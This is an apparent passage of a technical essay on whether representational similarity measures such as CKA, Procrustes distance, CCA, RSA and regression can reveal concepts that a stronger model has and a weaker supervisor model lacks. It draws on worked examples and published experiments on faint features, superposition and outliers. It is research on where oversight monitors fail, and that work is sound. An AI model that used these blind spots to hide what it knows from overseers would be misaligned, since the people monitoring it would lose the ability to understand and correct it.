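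These results explain why CKA displaced the CCA family as the usual choice, but they are weaker evidence for CKA than its popularity suggests. Kornblith and colleagues discuss Procrustes in an appendix but did not include it in the test, so the test gives no reason to prefer CKA to Procrustes. CKA's advantage also disappeared when they repeated the test on transformers, the architecture behind today's language models. They used ten translation models with 12 sublayers each and 75,804 tokens of text, and recorded activations at four points in each sublayer. Depending on the recording point, CCA with squared correlations matched between 87.8% and 95.3% of the sublayers, and linear CKA matched between 73.6% and 95.6%.

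The networks in this test also shared an architecture, a dataset and a task, and a measure did well if it matched layers at the same depth despite incidental differences between training runs. This bears on specificity, the second of the five premises. None of the networks had a concept removed, so CKA's score of 99.3% is no evidence that it would detect a missing one.

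## One missing concept, scored by every measure

An example small enough to calculate by hand shows how each measure responds to a missing concept, and how it responds when nothing is missing. Suppose the supervisor's layer encodes ten concepts along ten perpendicular directions. The concepts are uncorrelated across the inputs, and each has variance 1. We compare this supervisor with three possible stronger models:

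- **Case A, a missing concept.** The stronger model encodes the same ten concepts and an eleventh, also with variance 1.
- **Case B, a faint missing concept.** The eleventh concept has a variance of only 0.1.
- **Case C, a reweighted concept.** Both models encode the same ten concepts, but one of them has variance 4 in the stronger model. This would happen if four identical neurons tracked the concept there and only one did in the supervisor.

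An overseer would want a large difference in case A, a visible one in case B and none in case C.

### Working out the scores

With unlimited inputs and all dot products divided by the number of inputs, XᵀX and YᵀY are diagonal matrices. XᵀX holds the supervisor's ten variances, and YᵀY holds the stronger model's variances. In YᵀX, each shared concept has one nonzero entry, the product of its standard deviations in the two models. The row for the eleventh concept is all zeros.

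**Linear CKA** is ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖). If the eleventh concept has variance v, this is 10 / (√10 × √(10 + v²)), which gives 0.953 in case A and 0.9995 in case B. In case C, the reweighted concept has a standard deviation of 1 in X and 2 in Y, so it adds 4 to the numerator. The other nine concepts add 9. Since ‖YᵀY‖ is √(16 + 9) = 5, the score is 13 / (5√10) = 0.822.

**Squared Procrustes distance**, after scaling both matrices to length 1, is 2 − 2‖XᵀY‖\* / (‖X‖ ‖Y‖). Here ‖XᵀY‖\* is the sum of the singular values of XᵀY, which is 10 in cases A and B and 11 in case C. The distances are 2 − 20/√110 = 0.093 in case A, 2 − 20/√101 = 0.010 in case B and 2 − 22/√130 = 0.070 in case C.

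**Mean CCA** is 1 every time. Each of the supervisor's ten directions correlates perfectly with a direction in the other layer, and CCA finds only as many pairs as the narrower layer has directions, so it stops before the eleventh concept. SVCCA and PWCCA also give 1, because every correlation they average is 1.

**Regression** from the supervisor predicts the ten shared concepts perfectly and the eleventh not at all. It explains 10/11 of the stronger model's variance in case A, 10/10.1 in case B and all of it in case C. Regression from the stronger model explains all of the supervisor's variance in every case.

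For **RSA**, the squared distance between two inputs is a sum of squared differences, one per concept. If a concept's values are Gaussian with variance λ in one model and λ′ in the other, its squared differences have variances 8λ² and 8λ′² and covariance 8λλ′. These variances and covariances add across independent concepts, so the Pearson correlation between the two models' lists of squared distances is Σλλ′ / √(Σλ² × Σλ′²), which is also the formula for CKA.

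| Measure | A: missing | B: faint and missing | C: reweighted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.953 | 0.9995 | 0.822 |
| RSA (squared distances, Gaussian concepts) | 0.953 | 0.9995 | 0.822 |
| Squared Procrustes distance (0 means identical) | 0.093 | 0.010 | 0.070 |
| Mean CCA | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Stronger model's variance explained by supervisor | 0.909 | 0.990 | 1 |
| Supervisor's variance explained by stronger model | 1 | 1 | 1 |

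The RSA row is more fragile than the others. If the researcher takes the cosine of the two lists without first subtracting their averages, case A scores 0.992. Williams points out that this version is generally inflated and cannot fall below about one third for three inputs in a plane. The Gaussian assumption matters even more. If the eleventh concept is instead a yes-or-no property that 1% of the inputs have, scaled to variance 1, CKA stays at 0.953, but the Pearson version of RSA drops to 0.54 because the few inputs with the property now lie far from all the others. RSA on squared distances can be much more sensitive than CKA to a rare concept.

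Chance correlations between concepts shift all of these values somewhat when the number of inputs is limited. Xiong, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues prove in *Centered Kernel Distance* (2026) that no estimator of CKA or of squared Procrustes distance is unbiased, although correction can reduce the bias.

### Reading the scores as an overseer

By CKA, the stronger model with nothing extra (case C) differs most from the supervisor. An overseer who ranked the three models by their scores would investigate that one first and dismiss case B as a near-perfect match. A small reweighting of a shared concept can also lower CKA as much as a missing concept does. Raising the variance of one shared concept from 1 to about 2.2, which stretches its activations by a little under half, produces the same drop as case A. An 11% increase in variance is enough to match case B.

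Procrustes distance ranks case A slightly above case C, but it still rates the reweighted concept as a difference seven times as large as the faint missing one. Cloos, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains*, explain why CKA and Procrustes distance treat case B so differently. They replaced one principal component of a dataset with noise and found that CKA fell with the square of that component's variance, while the cosine of the Procrustes angle fell in proportion to the variance. Likewise, cutting the missing concept's variance to a tenth here makes the Procrustes difference about nine times smaller and the CKA difference about 93 times smaller. This is a practical problem because trained networks also have faint concepts.

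Reweighting can lower CKA much more than it does in case C. Suppose two models encode the same two concepts, with variances 1 and 0.01 in one model and 0.01 and 1 in the other. Their CKA is 0.02, although each predicts the other perfectly. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) shows more generally that scaling or duplicating features changes their weight in CKA, so two networks can compute the same function and still get a low score. Whether that is a fault depends on the purpose of the comparison. Kornblith and colleagues, who regard variance as part of the representation, would presumably call case C a real difference, even though no concept is missing.

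The symmetric measures also cannot show which model has the extra concept. Regression can, unless its results in the two directions are combined into one symmetric score. Almudévar and Ortega (2026), in *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information*, compute R² in both directions and report the smaller value, so that a model which merely contains another does not count as equivalent to it. *Bidirectional representational alignment between biological and artificial neural networks* (2026) uses 2R₁R₂/(R₁ + R₂), where R₁ and R₂ are the variances explained in the two directions. In case A these summaries give 0.909 and 0.952 whichever model has the extra concept, so an overseer should keep the two directions separate.

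Regression also ignores the reweighting in case C. Almudévar and Ortega saw the same effect in 12,459 pairs of layers from 58 image classifiers, where the match between two layers always improved when they allowed any linear map instead of only rotations and uniform scaling. One-way regression does best of the measures in the table because it detects both missing concepts, ignores the reweighted one and shows which model has more concepts. But in case B the shortfall is only 1%, which would be hard to tell from noise in a real layer. The example is also unusually clean, and *Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition* (2026) shows that superposition affects regression as well as CKA.

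None of the scores identifies the missing concept. They depend only on its variance and, for RSA, on how its values are distributed, so they would be the same if the eleventh concept were a program's running time or the language of its comments, given the same variance and distribution. Regression can help identify it, because the part of Y that regression fails to predict is, in this example, exactly the eleventh concept's value on every input. Someone would still have to look at the inputs with high values and work out what they have in common.

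### Similarity as agreement between probes

These scores are linked to linear probes, which brings them closer to the overseer's question. *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information* (Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams, 2024) defines a task as a list z with one target value per input. The best linear probe on each model's layer gives a readout of z, which is Xw for the supervisor and Yv for the stronger model. The dot product of the two readouts measures how well the models agree on that task.

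The best readout depends on the penalty. If the penalty falls only on large weights, the best readout from X is XXᵀz, up to a constant factor, and the agreement on one task is zᵀXXᵀYYᵀz. Suppose the tasks are random, with target values that have equal variance and are uncorrelated across inputs. The average agreement is then proportional to ⟨XXᵀ, YYᵀ⟩, the numerator of CKA. Dividing this average by the square root of the product of the corresponding averages for each layer with itself gives exactly CKA.

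If z is one of the encoded concepts in the example, this readout is the concept multiplied by its variance. The reweighted concept in case C therefore dominates the average, because its readout is four times as large in the stronger model as in the supervisor. The eleventh concept in case B produces a readout only a tenth as large as the others, so its absence barely affects the average.

If the penalty is on the size of the readout instead, the result is an ordinary least-squares fit, which ignores variance. When the two layers have the same number of dimensions, the normalized average is the mean squared canonical correlation. With ten dimensions against eleven, the two differ. CCA still gives 1, but the normalized average is 10/√110 = 0.953 in cases A and B. In case C it is 1. So this version of CCA detects the missing concept, however faint, and still ignores the reweighting. But it also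 gives full weight to every direction of noise in a real layer.

Procrustes distance limits an average of this kind but does not equal one. Harvey and colleagues prove upper and lower bounds on the average squared gap between the two readouts, given the Procrustes distance and the number of dimensions over which the difference between the layers is spread. In case A, with both layers scaled to length 1 and the weight penalty that gives CKA, the bounds are 0.002 and 0.100, and the true value is 0.009. A small Procrustes distance guarantees a small average gap, but the average gap can also be small when the Procrustes distance is large, because small discrepancies across many dimensions can add up to a large distance. Cloos and colleagues found a similar asymmetry when they adjusted artificial data to reach chosen pairs of scores against a brain recording. A high Procrustes score guaranteed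 a high CKA, but not the reverse.

### How an average hides one task

Suppose the eleventh concept in case A is running time, and the task is to predict it. The stronger model's readout is perfect. The supervisor's activations are uncorrelated with running time, so its best readout gives the same prediction for every program. Although the models don't agree at all on this concept, they agree completely on the ten they share, and their CKA is 0.953.

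A missing concept lowers CKA less when the models share more concepts. With k shared concepts of equal variance and one missing from the supervisor, CKA is √(k/(k + 1)). This is 0.995 for 100 shared concepts and 0.9995 for 1,000, even though the supervisor has no representation of running time in either case.

Cloos and colleagues produced a case of this using recordings from monkeys that had to judge either the colour or the motion of a field of dots. They started with random noise and adjusted it step by step to raise its CKA with the recordings. Even when the score was close to 1, a linear classifier identified whether a trial was about colour or motion less accurately from the artificial data than from the recordings.

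Harvey and colleagues' formula allows any distribution of tasks, including one that puts all the weight on running time. But using that distribution requires labels, so it has the same limitation as an ordinary probe.

Another option is to look for the worst task instead of the average. Harvey and colleagues give a formula for the lowest agreement on any task, but it is of little use when there are more inputs than neurons. In that case, there is always some target that no readout of a layer can predict at all, so even a model compared with itself has a lowest agreement of zero. The largest gap between the two readouts is more informative, since two readouts that are both zero have no gap. *GULP* (Boix-Adserà, Lawrence and colleagues, 2022) introduces a distance designed to control this gap on every task at once. It uses ridge regression, which adds a penalty of λ times the squared weights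 to the usual squared error. Its formula sums the squared gaps over a complete set of perpendicular tasks, so the total is an upper bound on the squared gap for any single task of unit size.

With λ = 0.01, a value that Boix-Adserà and colleagues use for image classifiers, the squared GULP distance is 0.81 in case A, 0.25 in case B and 0.009 in case C. This is the order an overseer would want, and the faint concept stands out far more clearly than in any row of the table. But the result depends on λ. GULP first scales each layer to a total variance of 1, so each concept's share shrinks as the number of concepts grows, and the penalty suppresses small shares. With 1,000 shared concepts and the same λ, a missing concept as strong as the others gives a squared distance of only 0.008. Lowering λ restores the signal but also lets in more noise. GULP is also symmetric, so the overseer would still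 need regression to tell which model has the extra concept.

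## Why faint concepts barely move the score

In theory, CKA barely changes when a supervisor lacks a concept that accounts for little of the stronger model's variance. This matters for oversight only if trained networks keep useful concepts in such low-variance directions. Experiments indicate that they do, and that common similarity measures miss the loss of a great many of these directions.

### Deleting most of a BERT layer

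*Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing* (Ding, Denain and Steinhardt, 2021) tests whether similarity measures detect changes that affect what a network can do (sensitivity) and stay stable under changes that don't (specificity). The experiments mainly use BERT, an early transformer language model whose base version has 12 layers of 768 neurons.

1. Take BERT's last layer and fit a linear probe that classifies sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. The probe gets 80% right, where guessing gets 50%.
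2. Delete principal components from the layer, starting with those that have the least variance, and measure the probe's accuracy again.
3. Use each similarity measure to compare the damaged layer with the original.
4. Count the damage as detectable once the dissimilarity exceeds the average dissimilarity between two BERT models trained from different random seeds.

The threshold in step 4 also makes sense for an overseer, because a missing concept has to stand out against the ordinary differences between training runs.

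CKA showed nothing unusual until 97% of the components had been removed, leaving about 23 of 768. By then the probe's accuracy had dropped to 63%. The first two columns of numbers in the table give the results of this test. The other two come from a later stage of the study, where Ding and colleagues checked whether larger dissimilarities went with larger differences in probe accuracy. A score of 1 would mean the two rank orders matched perfectly.

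| Measure | Components deleted before detection | Probe accuracy by then | Rank correlation when components are deleted | Rank correlation across layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PWCCA | about 55% | 75% | 0.870 | 0.829 |
| Procrustes | about 85% | 70% | 0.860 | 0.890 |
| CKA | 97% | 63% | 0.751 | 0.905 |

CKA changes little when faint components are deleted because it depends on the squares of their variances. If λᵢ is the variance of component i, the CKA between a layer and a copy with some components deleted is the square root of the share of Σλᵢ² that remains. The cosine of the Procrustes angle is the square root of the share of Σλᵢ that remains. Suppose one component has half of a layer's variance and 500 others split the rest equally. Deleting all 500 lowers CKA only to 0.999, but it lowers the Procrustes cosine to 0.71.

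PWCCA's good result contrasts with the ten-concept example, where it gave a perfect score despite the missing concept because it averaged over the narrower layer's directions. Ding and colleagues' formula averages over all the directions of the first layer, so if the intact layer comes first, each deleted direction counts as a correlation of zero. An overseer who uses PWCCA should therefore put the stronger model first.

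This test is also easier than the overseer's problem, because it removes hundreds of directions at once, while a single exclusive concept might occupy only one or a few.

### The price of counting every direction

PWCCA is the most sensitive of the three measures to deletion, but it is also highly sensitive to differences that usually matter little. Ding and colleagues took five pairs of BERT models that differed only in their random seed and compared every layer of one model in each pair with every layer of both. As measured by PWCCA, layer 7 of one model was further from layer 7 of the other than from any other layer of its own network, although depth affects probe accuracy much more than the seed does.

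CKA could tell the twin's layer 7 from layers 4 and 10 of the same network, while Procrustes needed a gap of four or five layers. Ding and colleagues suggest that different seeds mostly scramble the unimportant low-variance components, and that CCA-based measures give these components too much weight. An overseer who chose PWCCA for its sensitivity would get large differences between almost any two models.

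But some of what looks like seed noise reflects real differences in how models behave. Ding and colleagues also examined 100 copies of BERT that other researchers had fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The copies had the same starting point but different seeds, and they did about equally well on ordinary sentences. On trick sentences, where shared words wrongly suggest that one sentence follows from the other, their accuracy ranged from 0 to nearly 60%. Dissimilarities computed from ordinary sentences alone partly predicted these differences, and the measures more sensitive to faint directions predicted them better, with rank correlations of 0.568 for PWCCA, 0.551 for Procrustes and 0.462 for CKA.

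This success didn't extend to a harder case, in which both the pretraining and fine-tuning seeds varied. No measure had a rank correlation above 0.25 with accuracy on a test about antonyms, or above 0.13 on a test about numbers.

Procrustes was the most consistent of the three, but a larger comparison found no measure that was best overall. *ReSi* (Klabunde, Wald and colleagues, 2024) compared 24 measures on six tests, using image, language and graph networks. CKA ranked first for language, eighth for vision and eleventh for graphs, while Procrustes was always in the top half. CCA-based measures tended to do worse than those based on alignment or on tables of similarities.

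One of the six tests comes fairly close to the overseer's question. The experimenters planted hints in the training data that matched the correct label always, sometimes or only by chance. They trained a group of five networks at each level of reliability, then checked whether a measure rated networks from the same group as more alike than networks from different groups. A score of 1 means the measure separated the groups perfectly.

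CKA, Procrustes and RSA all scored 1.00 on an image classifier, but 0.38, 0.43 and 0.47 on BERT. The best measures on BERT, which compare each input's nearest neighbours in the two layers, reached only 0.64. GULP, which correctly ordered the three cases in the ten-concept example, scored 1.00 on the image classifier and 0.30 on BERT. So a measure can detect reliance on a different feature in one kind of network and largely miss it in another.

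### Two concepts learned equally well

Deletion experiments don't show which concepts a network keeps in its faint directions. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) studied this in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* by training networks on concepts of their own design. The small network described earlier, with an easy and a hard feature, comes from this paper. Each of its inputs was a list of zeros and ones. The easy feature was the value of one entry, and the hard feature was whether the sum of four other entries was odd, which is XOR extended to four entries.

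The network's outputs were perfectly accurate for both features, but the easy one accounted for about ten times as much variance in the last hidden layer as the hard one. This imbalance grew during training. The easy feature's variance kept rising long after the network had learned it, and rose fastest while the network was getting better at the hard one.

The network used the faint signal to produce its answers. Lampinen and colleagues computed the average difference between activations with and without the hard feature, then added a multiple of it to the activations or subtracted one. This flipped the network's answers about the hard feature without affecting its answers about the easy one, unless the change was extremely large. The hard feature needed a smaller change than the easy one because the activations for its two values were closer together.

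With only the layer's top two principal components, the network still answered the easy question perfectly but did no better than chance on the hard one. It needed at least four components to improve on the hard question. In networks trained on more easy features, each extra easy feature pushed the hard feature one component further down.

They then used RSA to compare networks trained on an easy task, a hard task, or both. The networks trained on both looked very similar to those trained only on the easy task (Lampinen et al., 2025). This result bears directly on the first premise. If we treat the easy-task network as the supervisor and the two-task network as the stronger model, the hard feature is an exclusive concept, and RSA barely detects it.

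In another comparison, networks trained on the same hard tasks scored as less similar to each other than to networks trained on easy tasks with the same inputs. The pattern held when cosine distances replaced Euclidean ones. A supervisor that lacks the hard concepts could therefore get a higher similarity score than one that has them.

### Why the hard concept ends up faint

Simple features tend to take up more variance, partly because networks usually learn them first. To test this, Lampinen and colleagues trained some networks on the hard feature until they had mastered it, then added the easy one. The gap narrowed, but the easy feature still took up more variance.

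The remaining reason is that a non-linear feature has several encodings that are not linearly equivalent, like the two XOR layers described earlier, while all the simple ways to encode "a is 1" are. A small calculation shows how this affects CKA. Layer P has the neurons "a and not b" and "b and not a", layer Q has "a or b" and "a and b", and layer R copies a and b. As before, a and b are independent and equally likely to be 0 or 1.

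In P and Q, each neuron has variance 3/16, and the two neurons in a layer have a covariance of ±1/16. Each neuron of P also has a covariance of ±1/16 with each neuron of Q, so the CKA of P and Q is (4/256) / (20/256) = 0.20. Each neuron of P or Q has a covariance of ±1/8 with each neuron of R, and the same formula gives a CKA of 0.63. P and Q, which both prepare XOR, therefore resemble each other much less than each resembles R, which does nothing. Lampinen and colleagues found the same pattern with RSA.

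XOR also explains only a third of the variance in P and in Q, even though both layers exist solely to compute it. The rest of the variance separates inputs that have the same XOR, such as 01 and 10 in layer P. So a hard feature looks fainter than the computation behind it, because the feature's share of the variance leaves out the intermediate steps.

Because a trained network can encode the hard feature in different ways, Lampinen and colleagues measured how much variance all 16 combinations of the four relevant inputs explained together, which covers every possible encoding. When the network had learned both features at once, a large gap between them remained. When it had learned the hard feature first, the gap vanished and sometimes reversed slightly. Learning order and the variety of encodings therefore account for most of the imbalance.

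The imbalance is a tendency with exceptions. Networks trained with the Adam optimizer and moderate dropout (randomly silencing neurons during training) slightly favoured the hard feature. ResNets, a family of image classifiers, learned colour before shape, but shape accounted for more variance when each image contained a single object. With several objects per image, colour and texture dominated again. In some transformers, how deeply brackets were nested accounted for the most variance in the encoder, even though it is not a simple feature.

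### Variance and function in language models

These networks are tiny, but a direction's variance can also be a poor guide to its importance in language models. In *Function Lives Where Variance Doesn't*, Quemy (2026) examined six models with between 70 million and 7 billion parameters. In GPT-2 small, two directions account for 90% of the final layer's variance, but removing the variation along them barely changes the model's predictions. Every model needed 70% to 90% of its dimensions to predict text nearly as well as it did with all of them, mostly because of rare words.

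Quemy also pushed GPT-2's final activations the same distance in different directions and measured how far the predicted probabilities moved. Directions chosen for their effect on the output moved the probabilities by 6.0 nats on average (a nat is a unit of information). Random directions moved them by 0.56 nats, and the eight highest-variance directions by only 0.12. *Variance Is Not Importance* (2026) reports that keeping only eight dimensions, with about 95% of GPT-2's variance, ruins its predictions.

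This can make CKA almost useless at some layers. In GPT-2 medium, a single direction accounts for at least 90% of the final layer's variance. If two models shared such a direction, their CKA would be at least 0.98 even if they had nothing else in common. Conversely, when Raju (2026), in *Geometric Stability*, deleted only the leading component from a representation, its CKA with the original fell to 0.27.

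Quemy found the extreme concentration of variance in the final layers of GPT-2 and the middle layers of the Qwen models, but not in the smallest Pythia model. Because the pattern differs between models, an overseer would have to check each layer before trusting a score.

### Are exclusive concepts likely to be faint?

There is reason to expect that faint concepts are not a random sample of what a model knows. That would make low sensitivity a more serious problem than if an overseer missed some exclusive concepts at random and found others. The argument below is an inference from the experiments above, which did not test it on pairs of supervisors and stronger models.

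1. A supervisor that is smaller or less trained than the stronger model will mostly lack concepts that are hard to learn. Lampinen and colleagues note that their hard feature needs a wider or deeper network, more training steps and more data than the easy one. These are the things a weaker model has less of.
2. The stronger model probably learned these concepts late, since networks tend to learn simple features first.
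3. Concepts that are non-linear and learned late tend to get little variance, even when the model computes them perfectly and relies on them.
4. CKA, Procrustes distance, RSA and regression all give less weight to concepts with less variance, and CKA weights them by its square.

If all four steps hold, these measures are least sensitive to the concepts an overseer most needs to find. One such concept seems to be whether a program becomes extremely slow on a worst-case input. This depends on how loops, data structures and inputs combine, and no single token reveals it.

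The first step is the easiest to doubt, because a supervisor can also lack a concept when the subject is missing from its training data. A stronger model trained on a lot of Finnish might represent simple facts about Finnish grammar with high variance, while a supervisor trained on no Finnish would lack them. Similarity measures should be better at detecting this kind of gap, at least if the inputs include Finnish text.

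The third step has the exceptions already described, and the evidence for it comes mainly from small networks with artificial tasks. Lampinen and colleagues do cite a compatible result from Fel and colleagues, who found that a ResNet trained on the large ImageNet collection of photographs learned simpler features earlier and relied on them more, though complex features still played a part. For large language models, the evidence shows that faint directions matter, but not that exclusive concepts lie in them.

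### Dropping the largest components

One obvious fix is to remove the dominant directions before comparing the models, and sometimes this works very well. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that the first principal component accounts for 91% to 97% of the variance in the GPT-2 and Pythia layers it examines. Two sparse autoencoders trained on the same layer of Pythia-160M from different seeds shared 4% of their features. After that component was removed, they shared 86%. Removing two components raised this only to 90%, and removing fifty left it at 84%.

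An even simpler fix in GPT-2 is to leave out the first token of each text. This reduces the first component's share of the variance from about 97% to 4%, so the giant component carries little information about the rest of the text. Leaving out the first token hardly helps in Pythia-160M, where the share drops only from 92% to 88%.

Removing a large component loses nothing useful if it is an artefact, but not all large components are artefacts. In the networks that Lampinen and colleagues studied, the largest components encoded the easy feature, which the network used. Removing them made the hard feature more prominent, but also discarded a concept that an overseer might want to compare. The overseer also would not know how many components to remove, because the position of the hard feature depended on how many easy features the network had learned.

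Dropping the largest components also removes much of what two networks share, since networks trained from different seeds agree mainly along those components. Kornblith and colleagues found that the last hidden layers of two image classifiers shared about ten dimensions, the same as the number of image classes. Without those dimensions, even two networks with the same concepts would score low, so a low score would no longer be evidence of a missing concept.

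### Whitening the activations

Whitening gives every direction the same variance and discards none, which seems a more principled remedy, but it also turns CKA into a form of CCA. CCA needs many more inputs than neurons and is sensitive to the random seed.

Lampinen and colleagues also object that ignoring variance introduces its own bias, because many directions in a layer are noise. The last hidden layer of their network, for example, has 64 neurons, but the network outputs only two features, so 62 of the 64 dimensions have no effect on the output. Whitening gives each direction 1/64 of the total weight, or 1.6%. Before whitening, the hard feature's share of the squared variances, which determine CKA, was at most about 1%. Whitening therefore raises the hard feature's weight only slightly, and it gives nearly all the remaining weight to directions that don't affect the output.

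A compromise is to whiten only the stronger directions. Kornblith and colleagues discuss a regularized form of CCA that can be tuned to lie between CCA, regression and CKA. In regularized whitening, a direction with variance λ ends up with variance λ/(λ + κ), where the researcher chooses κ. With κ = 0.001, the variance of a strong concept goes from 1 to 0.999, that of a faint concept from 0.01 to 0.91, and that of noise from 0.0001 to only 0.09. This is close to ideal, but if the noise directions also start with variance 0.01, they end up at 0.91 too, and no choice of κ separates them from the faint concept.

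Separating them requires information other than variance. Quemy weights each direction by how much moving along it changes the model's next-token probabilities. In all six models, when only a few dimensions were kept, this weighting preserved the predictions better than the best linear compression did. Quemy used the method to compress single models, but the same weights could in principle be used to compare two models, which would bring out faint directions that the stronger model relies on.

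Such weights have drawbacks too. Computing them requires access to the stronger model's parameters, and they leave out any concept that the model encodes but doesn't use. They are also hard to get right in earlier layers. At layer 6 of GPT-2, choosing 64 directions by their direct effect on the output gave a perplexity (a measure of prediction error) of 264, against 130 for the 64 highest-variance directions. Later layers amplify directions that have little direct effect on the output, so a researcher has to trace each direction's effect through the rest of the network.

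## Why a low score need not mean a missing concept

A similarity score can drop a long way even when the supervisor isn't missing any concept. The reweighted concept in the ten-concept example caused a small drop of this kind. Superposition can cause much larger drops, because two models can pack the same concepts into overlapping directions in different ways. In *Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition*, Liu, Issa and colleagues work out how this affects RSA, linear CKA and regression.

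### The same concepts, packed differently

Suppose two models encode the same n concepts in m neurons each, with m smaller than n. The concepts are uncorrelated and have variance 1. Each model represents each concept with a unit vector. A model's activation vector for an input is the sum of its unit vectors, each multiplied by its concept's value on that input.

1. Take the dot product of the activation vectors for two inputs. It is a sum over all pairs of concepts. Each pair contributes the value of one concept on the first input, times the value of the other on the second input, times the overlap (the dot product) of their directions.
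2. Collect the overlaps in an n × n table G. Its diagonal entries are all 1. If the directions were perpendicular, the other entries would be 0, and the dot product between two inputs would depend only on their concepts. Superposition makes many of the other entries nonzero.
3. CKA compares the two models' tables of dot products between inputs. With many inputs the concept values average out, which leaves CKA = ⟨G₁, G₂⟩ / (‖G₁‖ ‖G₂‖), where G₁ and G₂ are the overlap tables of the two models. RSA has the same limit if its tables contain dot products and the researcher compares them by Pearson correlation.

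The final formula contains only the overlaps, so the score depends entirely on how each model packs its concepts into neurons.

For example, suppose two models each encode the same 4,096 concepts in 512 neurons, using random directions unrelated to the other model's. Two random directions in 512 dimensions have an average squared overlap of 1/512, so a typical overlap is about 0.04. But each table has nearly 16.8 million entries off the diagonal, and their squares add up to about 32,760, compared with 4,096 for the diagonal. Multiplying the two tables entry by entry gives 4,096 from the diagonals, which match, while the products of the other entries cancel out because those entries are unrelated. CKA is therefore 4,096 / (4,096 + 32,760) = 0.11, although both models encode every one of these concepts.

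In general, the score is m/(m + n − 1). Liu and colleagues draw every weight from a normal distribution instead of fixing the lengths and get m/(m + n + 1), which is also 0.11 here. Both formulas are close to m/n when there are many more concepts than neurons.

Regression does no better here, although reweighting the concept did not affect it in the earlier example. The predicting layer captures only 512 of the 4,096 dimensions along which the concepts vary, so it explains about an eighth of the other layer's variance.

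The supervisor can still have all the information. According to compressed sensing, the theory of how to recover signals from few measurements, a method can recover every concept exactly if few are active at once. It needs roughly k ln(n/k) neurons, up to a constant factor, where k is the number of active concepts and n is the total number of concepts. With 20 of the 4,096 concepts active, k ln(n/k) is about 106. But recovery requires a non-linear step. The best linear estimate of a concept's value explains, on average, the same eighth of its variance, because it picks up interference from the other concepts.

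### When fewer shared concepts score higher

The calculation also works for models of different sizes that share only some of their concepts. If each model encodes n concepts and they share a fraction u of them, then CKA is approximately u / √((1 + n/m₁)(1 + n/m₂)), where m₁ and m₂ are the numbers of neurons. The table compares three supervisors with a stronger model that encodes 4,096 concepts in 2,048 neurons. Each supervisor also encodes 4,096 concepts.

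| Supervisor's neurons | Concepts shared with the stronger model | CKA |
|---|---|---|
| 2,048 | all | 0.33 |
| 2,048 | 70% | 0.23 |
| 512 | all | 0.19 |

The supervisor in the second row lacks more than 1,200 of the stronger model's concepts, while the one in the third row lacks none. An overseer who relied on CKA would investigate the supervisor in the third row.

Liu and colleagues found this rank inversion in simulations with 1,000 concepts per model. They varied the fraction of concepts the two models shared from 70% to 100% and made one model up to three times as wide as the other. Some pairs that shared fewer concepts scored higher than pairs that shared all of them but were more crowded.

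This is a particular problem for oversight because the supervisor is usually the smaller model. If it has to fit a similar number of concepts into fewer neurons, its score falls even if it has all the concepts. Results from trained networks are at least consistent with this. Kornblith and colleagues found that CKA between image classifiers rose towards 1 as the networks became wider, and Liu and colleagues suggest that wider networks have to compress less. But wider networks may also learn more of the same concepts, and the trend alone doesn't distinguish between the two explanations.

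A score of 0.11 is close to a worst case, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge, because it assumes that the two packings are unrelated. Networks with similar architectures and training data may well pack their concepts in similar ways. If their overlap tables matched, they would score 1 however crowded they were. Real concepts also occur together and differ in variance, and a few strong shared concepts could dominate both tables and keep the score high. Crowding is therefore a possible explanation for a low score, but the theory does not predict the score of any particular pair of language models.

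### Unpacking the concepts before comparing them

An overseer could try to undo the packing with sparse autoencoders and compare the concepts they recover. Liu and colleagues tested this in simulations with 1,024 concepts, of which 32 or 64 were active at a time. They first trained autoencoders on the true concept values. As long as there were enough neurons to make recovery theoretically possible, the concepts recovered from one model predicted the other model's activations almost perfectly. One model's raw activations predicted the other's less and less well as the layers became more crowded. Autoencoders trained on activations alone, the only option with a real model, restored most of the lost score.

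They then compared 630 pairs of layers from DINO and CLIP, two families of pretrained image models. In most pairs, one layer's sparse code predicted the other layer's activations better than its raw activations did. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because they trained the autoencoders jointly and required each model's code to reconstruct the activations of both models, so the code had already been trained to predict the other model before the comparison.

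In *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment*, Longon, Klindt and Khosla (2025) avoided this problem by training a separate autoencoder for each network. They compared pairs of image classifiers that differed only in their random seed. One network's dictionary entries generally predicted the second network's neurons better than the first network's neurons did. But when they used dictionary entries for both networks, the regression scores were nearly always lower than with the raw neurons. They suspect that the errors of the two autoencoders compound.

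Longon and colleagues also tried matching units one to one. Dictionary entries matched better than neurons in both vision transformer layers they tested and in a deep ResNet layer, but worse in an intermediate ResNet layer. They add that they cannot check how real networks arrange their concepts, so some of the gains may come from the autoencoders building new representations.

These results matter because an overseer would want dictionary entries for both models, to see which of the stronger model's entries have no counterpart in the supervisor. The autoencoders' own errors can lower the score in that comparison.

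### Copies that score near zero

CKA can also fall close to zero without any superposition. In one test in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022) compared a layer with a copy in which they had moved the activation vector of a single input away from the rest. They prove that as this distance grows, CKA approaches a limit, which for a typical input is about √d/n, where n is now the number of inputs and d is the effective number of dimensions. With 10,000 inputs and 100 dimensions of equal variance, the limit is 0.001, even though the activation vectors of the other 9,999 inputs are unchanged.

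In this example, CKA falls to 0.1 only when the moved input is about 100 times as far from the centre as a typical input. But language models do produce extreme outliers, such as the first token of each text in GPT-2, so a comparison with a model that has no such outlier could give a low score for this reason alone. Regression can also give a low score if only the stronger model has the outlier, because nearly all of that model's variance then comes from one input, which the supervisor's activations can barely predict.

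In a separate test, Davari and colleagues took the last layer before the output of a CIFAR-10 classifier and shifted the representations of one class in a direction that crossed none of the boundaries between classes. CKA quickly dropped to about 0, although a single linear classifier could still sort both the original and shifted versions with more than 90% accuracy. The shift resembles the reweighted concept in the ten-concept example, because it gives far more variance to a property that both versions already encode.

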